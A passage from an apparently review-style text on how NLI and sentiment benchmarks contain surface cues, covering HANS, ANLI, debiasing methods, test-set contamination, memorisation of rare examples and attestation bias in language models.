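More recent models show the same mixture. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) found that RoBERTa and a method in which GPT-4o judged the hypothesis against an image generated from the premise were both considerably less accurate on SNLI's hard items than on its easy ones. But the language models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reached 93–98% on newly written items without cues, so they don't need cues to draw such inferences.

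A dataset may still contain surface cues even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it, as Feng and colleagues argued in 2019, and the table has two good examples. On SICK, the network did no better than always guessing the largest class. But Lai and Hockenmaier had shown in 2014 that negation and the number of shared words predict SICK's labels well, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. A classifier that sees only one of the two texts cannot detect which words they share.

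DPR shows that the classifier may also be too weak to use information that is in the hypothesis. Each DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun replaced, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". Most people can tell that this is a poor reading without seeing the original sentence, but the network's accuracy was at chance.

### When the hypothesis repeats the premise

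The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses could produce a true one by deleting words from the caption that served as the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that are in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model might learn to label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests whether models judge entailment by the overlap between premise and hypothesis. It targets three versions of this rule. The broadest accepts any hypothesis built from the premise's words, a narrower one accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, and the narrowest accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. For each version, HANS has five sentence templates for which the rule gives the right answer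 and five for which it fails, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

The table gives an item on which each rule fails, with the accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| What the rule accepts | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words in any order | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
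| An unbroken stretch of words | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. Three older models did worse than BERT on most of the failing cases, scoring between 1% and 11%. BERT failed every pair that swaps subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists 97%. The workers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not following the rule.

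McCoy and colleagues traced the behaviour to the training data. Of the 2,419 pairs with complete word overlap in MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 (89%) support the rule and 261 contradict it. These pairs are only 0.6% of the training set, which limits what we can infer from HANS about MultiNLI scores. If the test set is similar, complete overlap can account for very little of BERT's 84% score, though a looser rule about partial overlap might account for more.

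BERT reached 100% on HANS after its training data was extended with 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates. It also improved from 28% to 73% on short comparisons from another dataset in which word overlap suggests the wrong label, so it had not simply memorised the templates. But when McCoy and colleagues left out the passive premises with entailed hypotheses and kept those with non-entailed ones, BERT labelled every entailed passive example as non-entailment. It seems to have replaced one rule with another, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

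*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports HANS scores for newer models. HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, so we can calculate the score on entailed pairs from the other two HANS columns.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS overall | Not entailed | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 87.7% | 67.7% | 36.4% | 99.0% |
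| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 77.3% | 54.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 73.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% | 75.5% |

The three models fine-tuned on MultiNLI still predict entailment far too often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model that Alavi prompted without fine-tuning, predicts it too rarely. Of the four models, it does worst on MultiNLI and best on HANS, which fits the idea that fine-tuning on MultiNLI teaches the shortcut. Its size could also explain the result, since it is much larger than the fine-tuned models, and Alavi ran it only once. All four are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so their scores are little evidence of how today's best systems handle overlap.

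### CB and RTE

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, but neither of the suite's entailment datasets was among them. CB's hypotheses come from its passages, so no worker wrote them with a label in mind.

Complete overlap is also nearly useless as a cue on CB, because every hypothesis repeats a clause of its premise almost word for word, whatever the label. A program that labelled every pair as entailment would score 41%, less than the 50% it would get by always choosing the most common label. CB is in effect a naturally occurring version of HANS's third pattern, with clauses under verbs like "know" and "think".

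The premise could still contain cues. Suppose the rules are to answer "entailment" if the verb is "know", "contradiction" after "I don't think" and "neither" for a question. These rules correctly label the passage about parents who "didn't know the kid was gone". They also work for an item printed in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), in which a speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" and the official label is "unknown". A model could learn such rules from examples, and it would be matching patterns. But CB was built to study which verbs and constructions commit a speaker to a claim, so it is hard to separate the surface cue from the inference.

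RTE comes from a series of annual competitions, and SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, includes a version that merges four years of the data. In one item, the text states that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". This is true, because a riding accident paralysed him in 1995, but the label is "false" because the text doesn't mention the accident. A model that judged the hypothesis using facts about Reeve from its training data would get this item wrong.

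Geng and colleagues placed RTE among the tasks that a model can solve by pattern matching, but older results are evidence against this. According to Wang and colleagues, scores on RTE were near chance, at about 56%, when GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, appeared in 2018. If the two classes are equally common, that score means models could answer about 12% of items without guessing, compared with 64% for counting single words on SST-2. By mid-2019 the best RTE score was 86.3%, nearly eight points below the human estimate. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to transfer learning, in which a model first trains on other data, and RTE was among the tasks that gained most from it.

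Word overlap seems to help a little. Poliak and colleagues cite a 2009 thesis by MacCartney, who ran a simple bag-of-words model on the early competitions and found the second year's test about 4% easier than the first and the third year's about 9% easier. If these are percentage points and the model did no worse than chance in the first year, it scored at least 59% in the third. But overlap can also mislead, as the Time Warner item shows.

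RTE may still contain shortcuts despite the low early scores. Its training set has only about 2,500 pairs, less than 1% of MultiNLI's, and a classifier may need more than that to learn which words predict the label. A pretrained model could also use looser cues that word counts don't capture, such as near-synonyms in the two texts. However, nobody in this literature has shown that surface cues solve RTE.

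### Items written to defeat a model

One way to keep shortcuts out of a dataset is to discard the examples a model already gets right. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit both. A model then classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

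When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Only misclassified pairs that passed this check could enter the test set. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The first round used BERT, and the later ones used groups of RoBERTa models so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which also used more varied passages.

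In one item, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment, as it would if it relied on words that the passage and hypothesis share. One of the three people who checked the pair chose neutral.

RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8% on MultiNLI and 31.1% on ANLI, slightly below the chance level of 33.3%. Adding ANLI's training data and a dataset of fact-checking claims raised the ANLI score to 53.7%, with 73.8% on round one, 48.9% on round two and 44.4% on round three.

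These ANLI scores are low partly because of how the dataset was built. The first round's test set contains only examples that BERT got wrong, so BERT scored zero on it. RoBERTa, which was not used to select those examples, scored 47.6% after the same training. Selecting examples this way removes those that a shortcut solves, but it also removes any others the model answers correctly, so a low score on ANLI does not by itself show that a model depends on shortcuts.

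The procedure could create new cues. If a model too often labels negated sentences as contradictions, workers will learn to put negations into true hypotheses, and negation will start to predict entailment. Nie and colleagues report that hypothesis-only models do poorly on their test sets, which is evidence against a strong cue of that kind, but not against cues that involve both the premise and the hypothesis.

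### Training models to rely less on cues

The simplest remedy is to remove the training examples that contain surface cues. Liu and colleagues dropped every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contained a pattern that predicted one label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of the data. InferSent's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.5% on hard items, but fell from 97.2% to 86.4% on easy items and from 84.5% to 80.9% on the whole test. The choice of pairs mattered, since training on a random sample of the same size gave 82.8% overall but only 56.0% on hard items.

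Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing examples with a surface cue can create a new cue. If we delete all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed pairs, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

Another approach, called product of experts, keeps all the data. A second, deliberately limited classifier receives only the suspected cues. During training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then uses these combined probabilities to compute the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. At test time, only the main model makes the predictions.

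Suppose there are two labels, the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the limited classifier gives the correct one 0.9 because of a negation. The combined probability of the correct label is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from an item the cue already explains. If the cue points the wrong way, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30, so such items now dominate the training.

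*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tests a related method that gives less weight to training pairs on which a hypothesis-only classifier is confident. The model reached 89.1% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 89.3% with ordinary training. Its agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, which Mathew interprets as less reliance on cues.

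That reading is doubtful. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only classifier exactly when that classifier was right, so the target agreement rate is the classifier's accuracy. Mathew gives this accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If the lower figure is correct, ordinary training was already within about four points of the target, and if the higher one is, the new method moved the model further from it.

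Alavi's experiments are more informative because they use HANS as an outside test. Training BERT with product of experts and a limited classifier built specifically around the HANS patterns raised its HANS score from 59.0% to 69.8% and lowered its MultiNLI score from 84.6% to 83.3%. On HANS, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 20.0% to 58.5%, so accuracy on entailed pairs must have fallen from 98% to about 81%. Part of the change is therefore that BERT predicts non-entailment more often, but the overall gain of nearly 11 points shows that it also got better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

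Alavi also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. He had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite training pairs according to 12 instructions, such as adding a negation or lengthening the hypothesis, while keeping the label the same. Another model filtered out rewrites whose label seemed to have changed. Further training on all 12 kinds of rewrite brought BERT to 64.7% on HANS, with almost no change on MultiNLI. The same method raised DeBERTa-v3 from 77.3% to 79.3% on HANS. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-v3, without the further training, raised the score by 18 points.

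Correcting for one cue at a time can lower accuracy. One program searched for harmful rewrites, starting with longer hypotheses, and training on those alone lowered BERT's HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%. Alavi explains such drops with a model in which cues add up like word weights. Suppose the meaning of an item contributes +2 to the correct answer, the length of the hypothesis +1.5 and word overlap −3. The total is +0.5, so the answer is correct. If training removes the influence of length, the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong.

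Finding the shortcuts automatically proved harder still. Alavi had a language model compare pairs that BERT got wrong or was unsure about with pairs BERT had classified confidently, and suggest how the two groups differed. The suggestions that passed the later checks mostly concerned style, such as complex or emotive phrasing. Word overlap did not come up in any run. The accompanying word statistics covered one sentence at a time, so they could not show overlap between the two sentences in a pair. The rewriting step did not fill this gap, since at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, the kind on which BERT fails in HANS.

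## Do models remember the test items or exploit cues in them?

Copies of MultiNLI, RTE and SST-2 have been on the web for years, so the web text used to train a language model may include the test items, perhaps with their labels. The model could then score well by memorising them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish such memorisation from the use of surface cues. They damaged the items, for example by deleting every noun, and measured how often models still chose the right label.

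Suppose an entailment item has the premise "The manager showed the visitors the factory" and the hypothesis "The manager never met the visitors". Without nouns, these become "The showed the the" and "The never met the". A model might still answer "contradiction" because it saw the item in training and recognises the remaining words, or because items containing "never" usually have that label.

If models have memorised the test items, then when the items are damaged, they should perform best on those whose text is in their training data and on the benchmarks that have leaked most. They should do worse on items written after training ended. If models rely on cues, they should perform best on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can label, even new ones. That advantage should disappear when the damage removes the cue words.

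### Measuring what survives

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and, for comparison, RoBERTa and other encoders fine-tuned on the tasks. Four of the language models, Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, have public weights, and OLMo's training data are public too. The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, ran on a hosting service. All the language models except Grok answered without reasoning first.

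Their main measure is R, the retained share already used for the shuffled film reviews. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% after the nouns were removed. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5/54.5, or 72%. On RTE, RoBERTa had a similar drop, from 70.8% to 54.0%, but chance is 50%, so R = 100 × 4.0/20.8, or 19%. R is unstable when the clean score is close to chance. On the third round of ANLI, the entailment dataset that people wrote to fool models, a RoBERTa model had a clean score of 45.5%, so a one-point change in the damaged score changes R by about eight points.

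Removing words can also push a model towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in MultiNLI, RTE and the first round of ANLI. Its scores for the possible answers may still have varied between items in ways that helped identify the correct one. To use this information, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items, then picked the answer with the highest result. Suppose "yes" averages 3 and "no" averages 1, and one item gets 2.5 for "yes" and 1.4 for "no". The raw answer is "yes", but subtracting the averages leaves −0.5 and +0.4, so the corrected answer is "no".

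This correction raised DeepSeek's retained share on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%. The correction requires the scores for a whole test set, so the higher figure reflects how much information the model's scores contain, which may be more than a user would get from a single answer.

### MultiNLI, ANLI and RTE without nouns

| Model | R on MultiNLI | R on ANLI | R on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | 19% |
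| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 30% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 37% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 17% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% | 34% |

The models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. RoBERTa kept the most on MultiNLI, and it learned the task from MultiNLI's training items, which are separate from the test items. A model therefore doesn't need to have read the test items to keep much of its performance without nouns.

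However, the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI has more than one cause. When numbers were deleted, the four open models kept 96–98% on MultiNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. ANLI items apparently depend more on figures and dates, and may depend more on names too. Deleting nouns could therefore hurt a model more on ANLI than on MultiNLI even if it had no access to cues.

When the open models saw only nouns and verbs, they kept 30–38% on MultiNLI. Adding adverbs back raised this to 49–59%, but the same change added no more than five points on ANLI. Standard word-class labels count "not" and "never" as adverbs, so this is what we would expect if negation words give away labels in MultiNLI, although negation is also part of what a sentence means.

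This experiment included two datasets from the nine-dataset suite, RTE and SST-2. RTE resembles ANLI more than MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 47.7% on RTE, below the 52.7% that always answering "not entailed" would score, so cues in the hypothesis seem to be of little use there. The low retained shares do not rule out shortcuts based on word overlap, because deleting the nouns also removes many of the words that appear in both premise and hypothesis. On SST-2, models kept most of their performance after the damage, as expected from the word-count results.

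### Looking for traces of the test items

In one of three checks for signs of contamination, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen to guess it. On tasks with sentence pairs, Qwen recovered the exact word 43–70% of the time, but often it only had to copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%. The rate for MultiNLI was 29%, within the range of 27–34% for the three rounds of ANLI.

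The second method, Min-K%++, scores a passage using the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A passage from the training data should contain few very unlikely tokens and so score higher. The first two rounds of ANLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia, scored highest with OLMo 3 32B, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

They also searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo, for sequences of 13 tokens from the items. They found text from 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, 24% of those in RTE and 21% of those in MultiNLI. They found few of the longer hypotheses, only 18 of 448 from MultiNLI and 3 of 25 from RTE. ANLI therefore has more of its source text in the training data than MultiNLI, yet removing nouns lowers performance more on ANLI.

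Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premise they had found in the search with the other items in the same benchmark. They did this for four models, four entailment test sets and five kinds of damage, making 80 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 7 of them, when chance alone would produce about four. The differences went in both directions and averaged −0.8 points.

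This is good evidence that familiarity with source texts does not make models robust. It is weaker evidence about memory of the test items, because reading a Wikipedia passage is different from reading a labelled pair that uses it. The search found too few hypotheses for a similar comparison. It would also miss reformatted copies, and nobody outside the companies can run it on the hosted models' training data.

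In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models from scratch, so they knew exactly what text each had read. They compared each model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the items that did not overlap with that text, and found virtually no inflation on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. However, the smaller model never rose above chance on these three datasets, so only the results from the 70-billion-parameter model are a real test of whether contamination inflates scores.

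### Items with and without cues

To test the role of cues directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided MultiNLI into easy and hard items in the same way as Gururangan and colleagues. Their hypothesis-only classifier, which counted words and word pairs, labelled 54.3% of the items correctly. When nouns were removed from the items, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when the premise was removed. A difference is unsurprising in the last case because the split depends on how well a classifier does without the premise.

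When only nouns and verbs remained, Qwen and both OLMo models lost 2.3–4.4 points more on the easy items. Removing the other words takes out function words such as "no" and "not", which are among the strongest cues in MultiNLI. If the easy items were just easier in general, which could also explain the results above, they should have kept their advantage.

The other five models did not consistently show the same pattern on MultiNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy items when the nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore leave open the possibility that the hosted models memorised MultiNLI or use cues the classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap.

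New items avoid the problem of unknown training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used sentences that first appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 as premises. They had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not among the models tested, write the hypotheses. Some hypotheses were written under MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others under instructions that ruled out known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. After discarding disagreements and flagged items, the researchers had 168 MultiNLI-style pairs and 148 cue-free pairs. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, bringing the total to 368.

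| What remained of the item | R on MultiNLI-style items | R on cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free items when the nouns were removed. Seven of the models also received the items with only nouns and verbs, and all seven then kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. Memory of test items cannot explain either result. Neither can an inability to work without cues, because the models labelled nearly all the cue-free items correctly when the text was intact.

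Every model also kept a larger share on the new MultiNLI-style items than on MultiNLI. If remembering MultiNLI helped much, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because the new items contain stronger cues. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them, 11 points higher than on MultiNLI.

Much of the contrast with ANLI remains unexplained. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B kept 57% on the cue-free items and 19% on ANLI, although both sets lack most of the known hypothesis cues. ANLI's difficult passages and its reliance on names and numbers probably explain part of the difference. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer than the MultiNLI-style ones, and most of the new items had only one human label, from volunteers who were not native English speakers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend a larger set with several labels per item.

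### A model that reasons, and a test that rewards knowledge

Grok 4.7 always reasons before answering, and its retained share was almost as large on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but reasoning may not be the reason. Grok supplied no answer scores, so the researchers could not correct for drift towards one answer, and they tested only 400 items per task. Without that correction, DeepSeek's retained share on MultiNLI would have been less than half as large, so uncorrected scores could also hide a difference between the two datasets in Grok's results. On the new items, Grok showed the same preference for MultiNLI-style hypotheses as the other models.

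A model may also perform well on damaged inputs because it has already learned the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores "yes" higher for a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than for one whose answer is no. Without the evidence, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26–51% on MultiNLI without premises.

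A model can do well on damaged input without remembering the test item or using a shortcut in its wording. On BioASQ, a classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always choosing the more common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, and attribute the models' performance mainly to biomedical knowledge. Removing function words made little difference on BioASQ, though it greatly hurt performance on MultiNLI.

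### Contamination of the datasets in the suite

Researchers have found text from some of the nine datasets in training data. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, searched the model's training data for sequences of words from benchmark items and found overlap for 152 of RTE's 277 validation items (55%) and 15 of CB's 56 (27%). One shared sequence was enough to count an item as overlapping, so many of these matches may be passages from news stories or books that the datasets also used.

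*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes between test items whose input alone appears in the training data and those whose input appears with its label. A model trained on the input alone may recognise the text, but it could return the label from memory only if the label was in the training data too.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted an item as contaminated only if all its input fields occurred in the same document, a stricter test than shared word sequences. It found instances of GLUE and SuperGLUE, the collections that include SST-2, RTE and CB, in large training corpora such as C4 and RedPajama. But 67 of the 82 datasets it looked for were not in any of the four corpora it searched. Contamination differs between datasets and corpora, so we cannot infer it from a benchmark's age alone.

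When the training data are private, researchers have to look for contamination in a model's output. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the beginning of an item, with the name of its dataset and split, and asked for the rest. GPT-4 reproduced items from both the training and test splits of AG News. For RTE, it produced near-copies from the training split but not from the validation split. GPT-3.5 did not reproduce items from either dataset.

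News stories circulate widely, so GPT-4 might have completed an AG News item from a copy of the story outside the dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu controlled for this by repeating the request without naming the dataset. On the test split, word overlap with the true ending averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt named AG News, and 0.16 when it didn't. That difference suggests that GPT-4 was trained on the dataset itself.

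The negative result for RTE's validation split is less conclusive because the experiment used only ten items from each split. If GPT-4 could reproduce one in ten items exactly, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects similar findings. It lists 432 cases of contamination across corpora and models, 317 of which concern test sets. It counts any contaminated share above zero as a case, so we can infer little from the total about how much scores rose.

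A model may also store an item without benefiting from it. *Data Contamination* (2022) therefore measures memorisation and exploitation separately, using BERT models deliberately trained on text that included SST-2, SST-5 (the five-label version of the film-review task) or SNLI. The searches for overlapping text show that AG News, RTE and CB were at risk in particular models. They do not measure exploitation, so they do not show that memory raised the scores Geng and colleagues report for Llama.

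### Learning from rare training examples

A model may also memorise labelled training examples and use them on new test items. According to Vitaly Feldman's 2020 long-tail theory, this can improve accuracy when a dataset contains many rare kinds of example. If a kind appears in only one training sentence, the model has no general pattern to learn and may have to store that sentence's label.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on SST-2, SNLI and Yahoo Answers with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They gave each training example z, with text x and label y, a memorisation score:

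M(z) = −dP(y | x) / dε.

Here ε is a small reduction in the weight of that example during training, and P(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to its label. A high score means the model's answer for an example depends heavily on having trained on it. Retraining the model once for every example would take too long, so Zheng and Jiang estimated the effect from the slope and curvature of the training loss.

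The most memorised examples in SST-2 were unusual. One negative sentence begins with praise, "Starts out with tremendous promise", before a complaint about clichés. By contrast, "A mess" had a memorisation score of zero. In the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 15% in the least memorised tenth. In SNLI, the most memorised entailments included rare pairs of synonyms, such as "keyboard" and "piano", which occurred together only twice in the training data.

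Zheng and Jiang then removed the most memorised examples and trained the model again. Removing the top 30% from SST-2 lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70 points. On a test of 1,821 sentences, these drops amount to about 26 and 13 more errors. Removing memorised examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal did on SNLI and Yahoo Answers.

Rare examples helped on all three datasets, but the extra benefit on SST-2 was small and may not have come from memorising them. The memorised film reviews often contrast praise with criticism, and a model could use them to learn how such contrasts usually work. Removing the reviews takes away examples of this general pattern as well as the individual sentences.

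*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) repeated the removal on SST-2 with two versions of DistilBERT, one with only its final classification layer trained and the other with all its layers trained. As more of the memorised examples were removed, the gap between their errors narrowed slightly, which fits the idea that the fully trained version benefits more from rare examples. Removing a large share made both versions much worse, because it also removed ordinary examples. The same problem could affect Zheng and Jiang's 30% removal.

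Later work, including the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), has treated Zheng and Jiang's findings as support for Feldman. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and suggests that memorised rare examples help models handle new combinations of familiar features. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), Dankers and Titov studied where models store memorised examples across 12 text classification tasks. They found that memorisation builds up gradually across a network's layers, in a way that depends on the task.

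Memorising can even depend on reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit additions, 5% of which were labelled with wrong answers. The models first learned to add, and gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums before they memorised the wrong ones. After that, the researchers could still read the first digit of the correct sum from an intermediate layer about half the time, although the models almost always output the memorised answer.

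In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, a model must first identify the mentor. When Du and colleagues erased information about the mentor inside the network, the models also became worse at giving memorised wrong answers, even though recalling those answers did not require knowing the mentor. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so models may process film reviews differently. But the results show that evidence of memorisation does not by itself rule out reasoning about the same item.

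### Judging a hypothesis by whether it is true

The RTE item about Christopher Reeve's accident illustrates another kind of memory. A model can get it wrong because it was trained on other text about Reeve, even if it has never seen the item itself.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to accept a hypothesis because its training data seem to support it, whatever the premise says. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, three leading models of the time, on short pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise at random, which might give "George Bush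 resided in Texas", so that the hypothesis should no longer follow.

After the premises were altered, GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had called true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered premises did entail their hypotheses, so some of these answers were correct, but too few to explain GPT-3.5's 41.3% rate.

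The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation, since a reader might accept a sentence of the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]" simply because the hypothesis is true. But the prompt included worked examples that warned against this. One said that "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", even though Google did buy it. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true changed the rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

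Changing the names in an item also affected the answers. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid for any country and food. Yet the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3% when McKenna and colleagues substituted other well-known names of the same type, and to 66.5% when they used rare names. They conclude that models use names to retrieve facts, which makes familiar names more distracting in new combinations. Some of the new sentences were also odd, such as Helsinki exporting apples, which may have contributed to the drop.

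The effect on benchmark scores depends on how often a hypothesis's truth matches its label. McKenna and colleagues separated items where the two agreed from items where they conflicted, and scored models with an AUC-based measure that gives random guessing 0% and a perfect classifier 100%. On data from the first RTE competition, GPT-3.5 scored 84.6% when they agreed and 47.5% when they conflicted. The conflict barely affected PaLM, the stronger model, which scored 87.1% and 83.4%. On the short pairs, where each inference holds in only one direction, PaLM fell from 79.1% to 31.5%.

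*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the hypothesis-only results on SNLI. Both let a model answer without the premise, but SNLI's cues come from how people wrote its examples, while attestation bias comes from general training text. Removing cues from a benchmark would therefore leave attestation bias in place.

Word frequency is another, partly legitimate cue. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific claim often entails a more general one. For example, if someone whispers to you, they talk to you. A model can therefore do fairly well by accepting a hypothesis whose verb is more common than the premise's verb. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found this pattern in several datasets, including RTE. In RTE, it was most visible in pairs without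 entailment, where the premise's verbs were on average more frequent than the hypothesis's.

Models used the pattern. Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 74.0% on short pairs where frequency favoured the right answer and 61.7% where it favoured the wrong one. After fine-tuning on entailment data, these rose to 85.2% and 62.5%. Almost all of the improvement was on pairs where the cue worked, so fine-tuning seems to have increased the model's reliance on frequency more than it improved its judgement of entailment. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3% and 70.6% before fine-tuning, so size alone did not remove the gap. Cheng and colleagues did not test how much frequency contributes to scores on RTE itself.

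Researchers have since found similar effects of belief in tests of pure logic. The argument "All dogs are mammals; all poodles are mammals; therefore all poodles are dogs" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several earlier studies in which models tended to accept such arguments. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that measured this tendency with 960 arguments balanced by validity and believability. A system scored well only if it was accurate and its answers did not depend on whether the conclusion was believable.

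One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that believability strongly affects Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It also warns that noise can show up as bias in the competition's measure when the sample is small, so differences between entries should be interpreted cautiously.

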